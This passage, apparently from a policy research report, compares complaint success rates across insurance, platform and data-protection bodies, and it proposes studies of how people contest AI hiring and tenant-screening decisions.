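Medicare Advantage patients challenged refusals at more than ten times the rate of HealthCare.gov patients, so the Medicare Advantage figures do not generalise even to other American health insurance. Many of the HealthCare.gov refusals concerned bills for care patients had already received, so those patients may have had less at stake, or may not have owed the money themselves. Using either rate to estimate how often people challenge AI hiring or housing decisions would be guesswork.

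The platform figures come from independent bodies set up under the EU's Digital Services Act, which review decisions such as the removal of a post. These bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in those six months. Platforms normally have to tell users why they removed something and whether they used automated means, so these complainants know far more than the tenant did. Platforms do not have to follow the rulings, so the 52% may overstate how many users got their post or account back. The overall figure also does not show how people harmed by someone else's post fared.

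Data protection complaints cover the subject most relevant to the tenant, the use of inaccurate personal data, but their statistics are the hardest to interpret. Fines go to the state, and a company can be fined without correcting the complainant's file or correct it without being fined, so the 1.3% is almost no help in judging how complainants fared. Ireland's authority reported that it concluded 10,510 cases from individuals in 2024. Most of these had nothing to do with AI, and a concluded case may have ended in a correction, an explanation or a letter saying that the company had done nothing wrong.

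### Sending test complaints through real chains

Researchers could build on the Comptroller's auditors' telephone calls. They would recruit volunteers with a confirmed error in a screening file, such as somebody else's eviction, and help each one complain to the landlord, the vendor or a regulator. Then they would record who replied, whether the complaint reached a company that could correct the error, whether the correction spread to the other companies, and how long it took.

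About 400 complaints would be enough to estimate a success rate to within roughly five percentage points. The auditors made only 12 calls, so their estimate had a range of about 50 points. Researchers would need more complaints to compare landlords with vendors, or one type of error with another.

Using real errors would be slower than inventing complaints, but regulators would not waste time on fictitious cases, and the volunteers might get their files corrected. The volunteers would not be typical, since they would already know about the error and have help. The results would therefore show how well the later stages work for a well-prepared complainant, which is probably the best case.

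For AI agents, the test could start with a harmless action against a website whose owner has agreed to take part. The owner would receive only the traffic records and would try to reach the operator through the cloud host and the company behind the agent. This would measure how often a stranger's complaint reaches the operator, without waiting for another break-in.

### Following people who receive a notice

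From January 2027, Colorado will require notices after adverse outcomes, and researchers could use them to study the earlier stages. A large employer or screening company could agree to send each person one of two versions at random. Both would meet the legal requirements, but one would also name the vendor and link directly to a correction form. Researchers could compare how many people in each group asked for their data, disputed an error and got the decision changed.

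If 5% of people responded to the ordinary notice and 8% to the fuller one, a study with about 1,100 people in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should rely on the companies' records as far as possible, because a questionnaire could prompt complaints. They could interview a smaller group afterwards to find out why most people did nothing.

This study would miss people whom the operator never notified, and it would not show how many refusals were wrong. Researchers would need a random sample of refusals, including those nobody challenged, to measure that. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services took this approach in a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage insurance plans. Experts reviewed a sample of treatment requests that the plans had refused during one week in 2019 and found that 13% had met Medicare's coverage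 rules.

A similar review of tenant-screening files could check names and dates of birth against court records. It would find mistakes like the tenant's even if the applicants had never heard of the vendor. Hiring would be harder to review because careful people can disagree about who deserved an interview, but reviewers could still check whether the software had read the applicant's qualifications correctly.

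The main obstacle is getting access to companies' files on refusals. Companies have little reason to share these with researchers who may find illegal decisions, and some employers kept their bias audits private for much the same reason. A regulator may have to require the review, or agree not to fine the company over what the sample shows as long as it corrects the errors and tells the people affected.

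### Publishing outcomes by type of defendant

Regulators and ombudsmen could publish more useful figures from the complaints they already have. For each closed case, they could record whether the complaint was against an operator, a vendor, a model developer or a cloud host, and whether anyone confirmed that an AI system was involved. They could also record whether the complainant received a correction, a new decision, money or nothing.

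A single average success rate could mislead someone advising a tenant on where to complain. Suppose a regulator upholds 40 of 100 complaints against landlords and two of 20 against screening vendors. Its overall rate is 35%, but its rate for complaints against vendors is only 10%.

The 10% success rate could mean that vendors rarely make mistakes, that complainants could not get the vendor's records, or that the regulator repeatedly decided the landlord was responsible. Regulators should also publish why they closed the unsuccessful cases. If most of the 18 failed complaints had gone to the wrong body or lacked a log the vendor had already deleted, the low success rate would not be evidence that the vendor had treated those people correctly.
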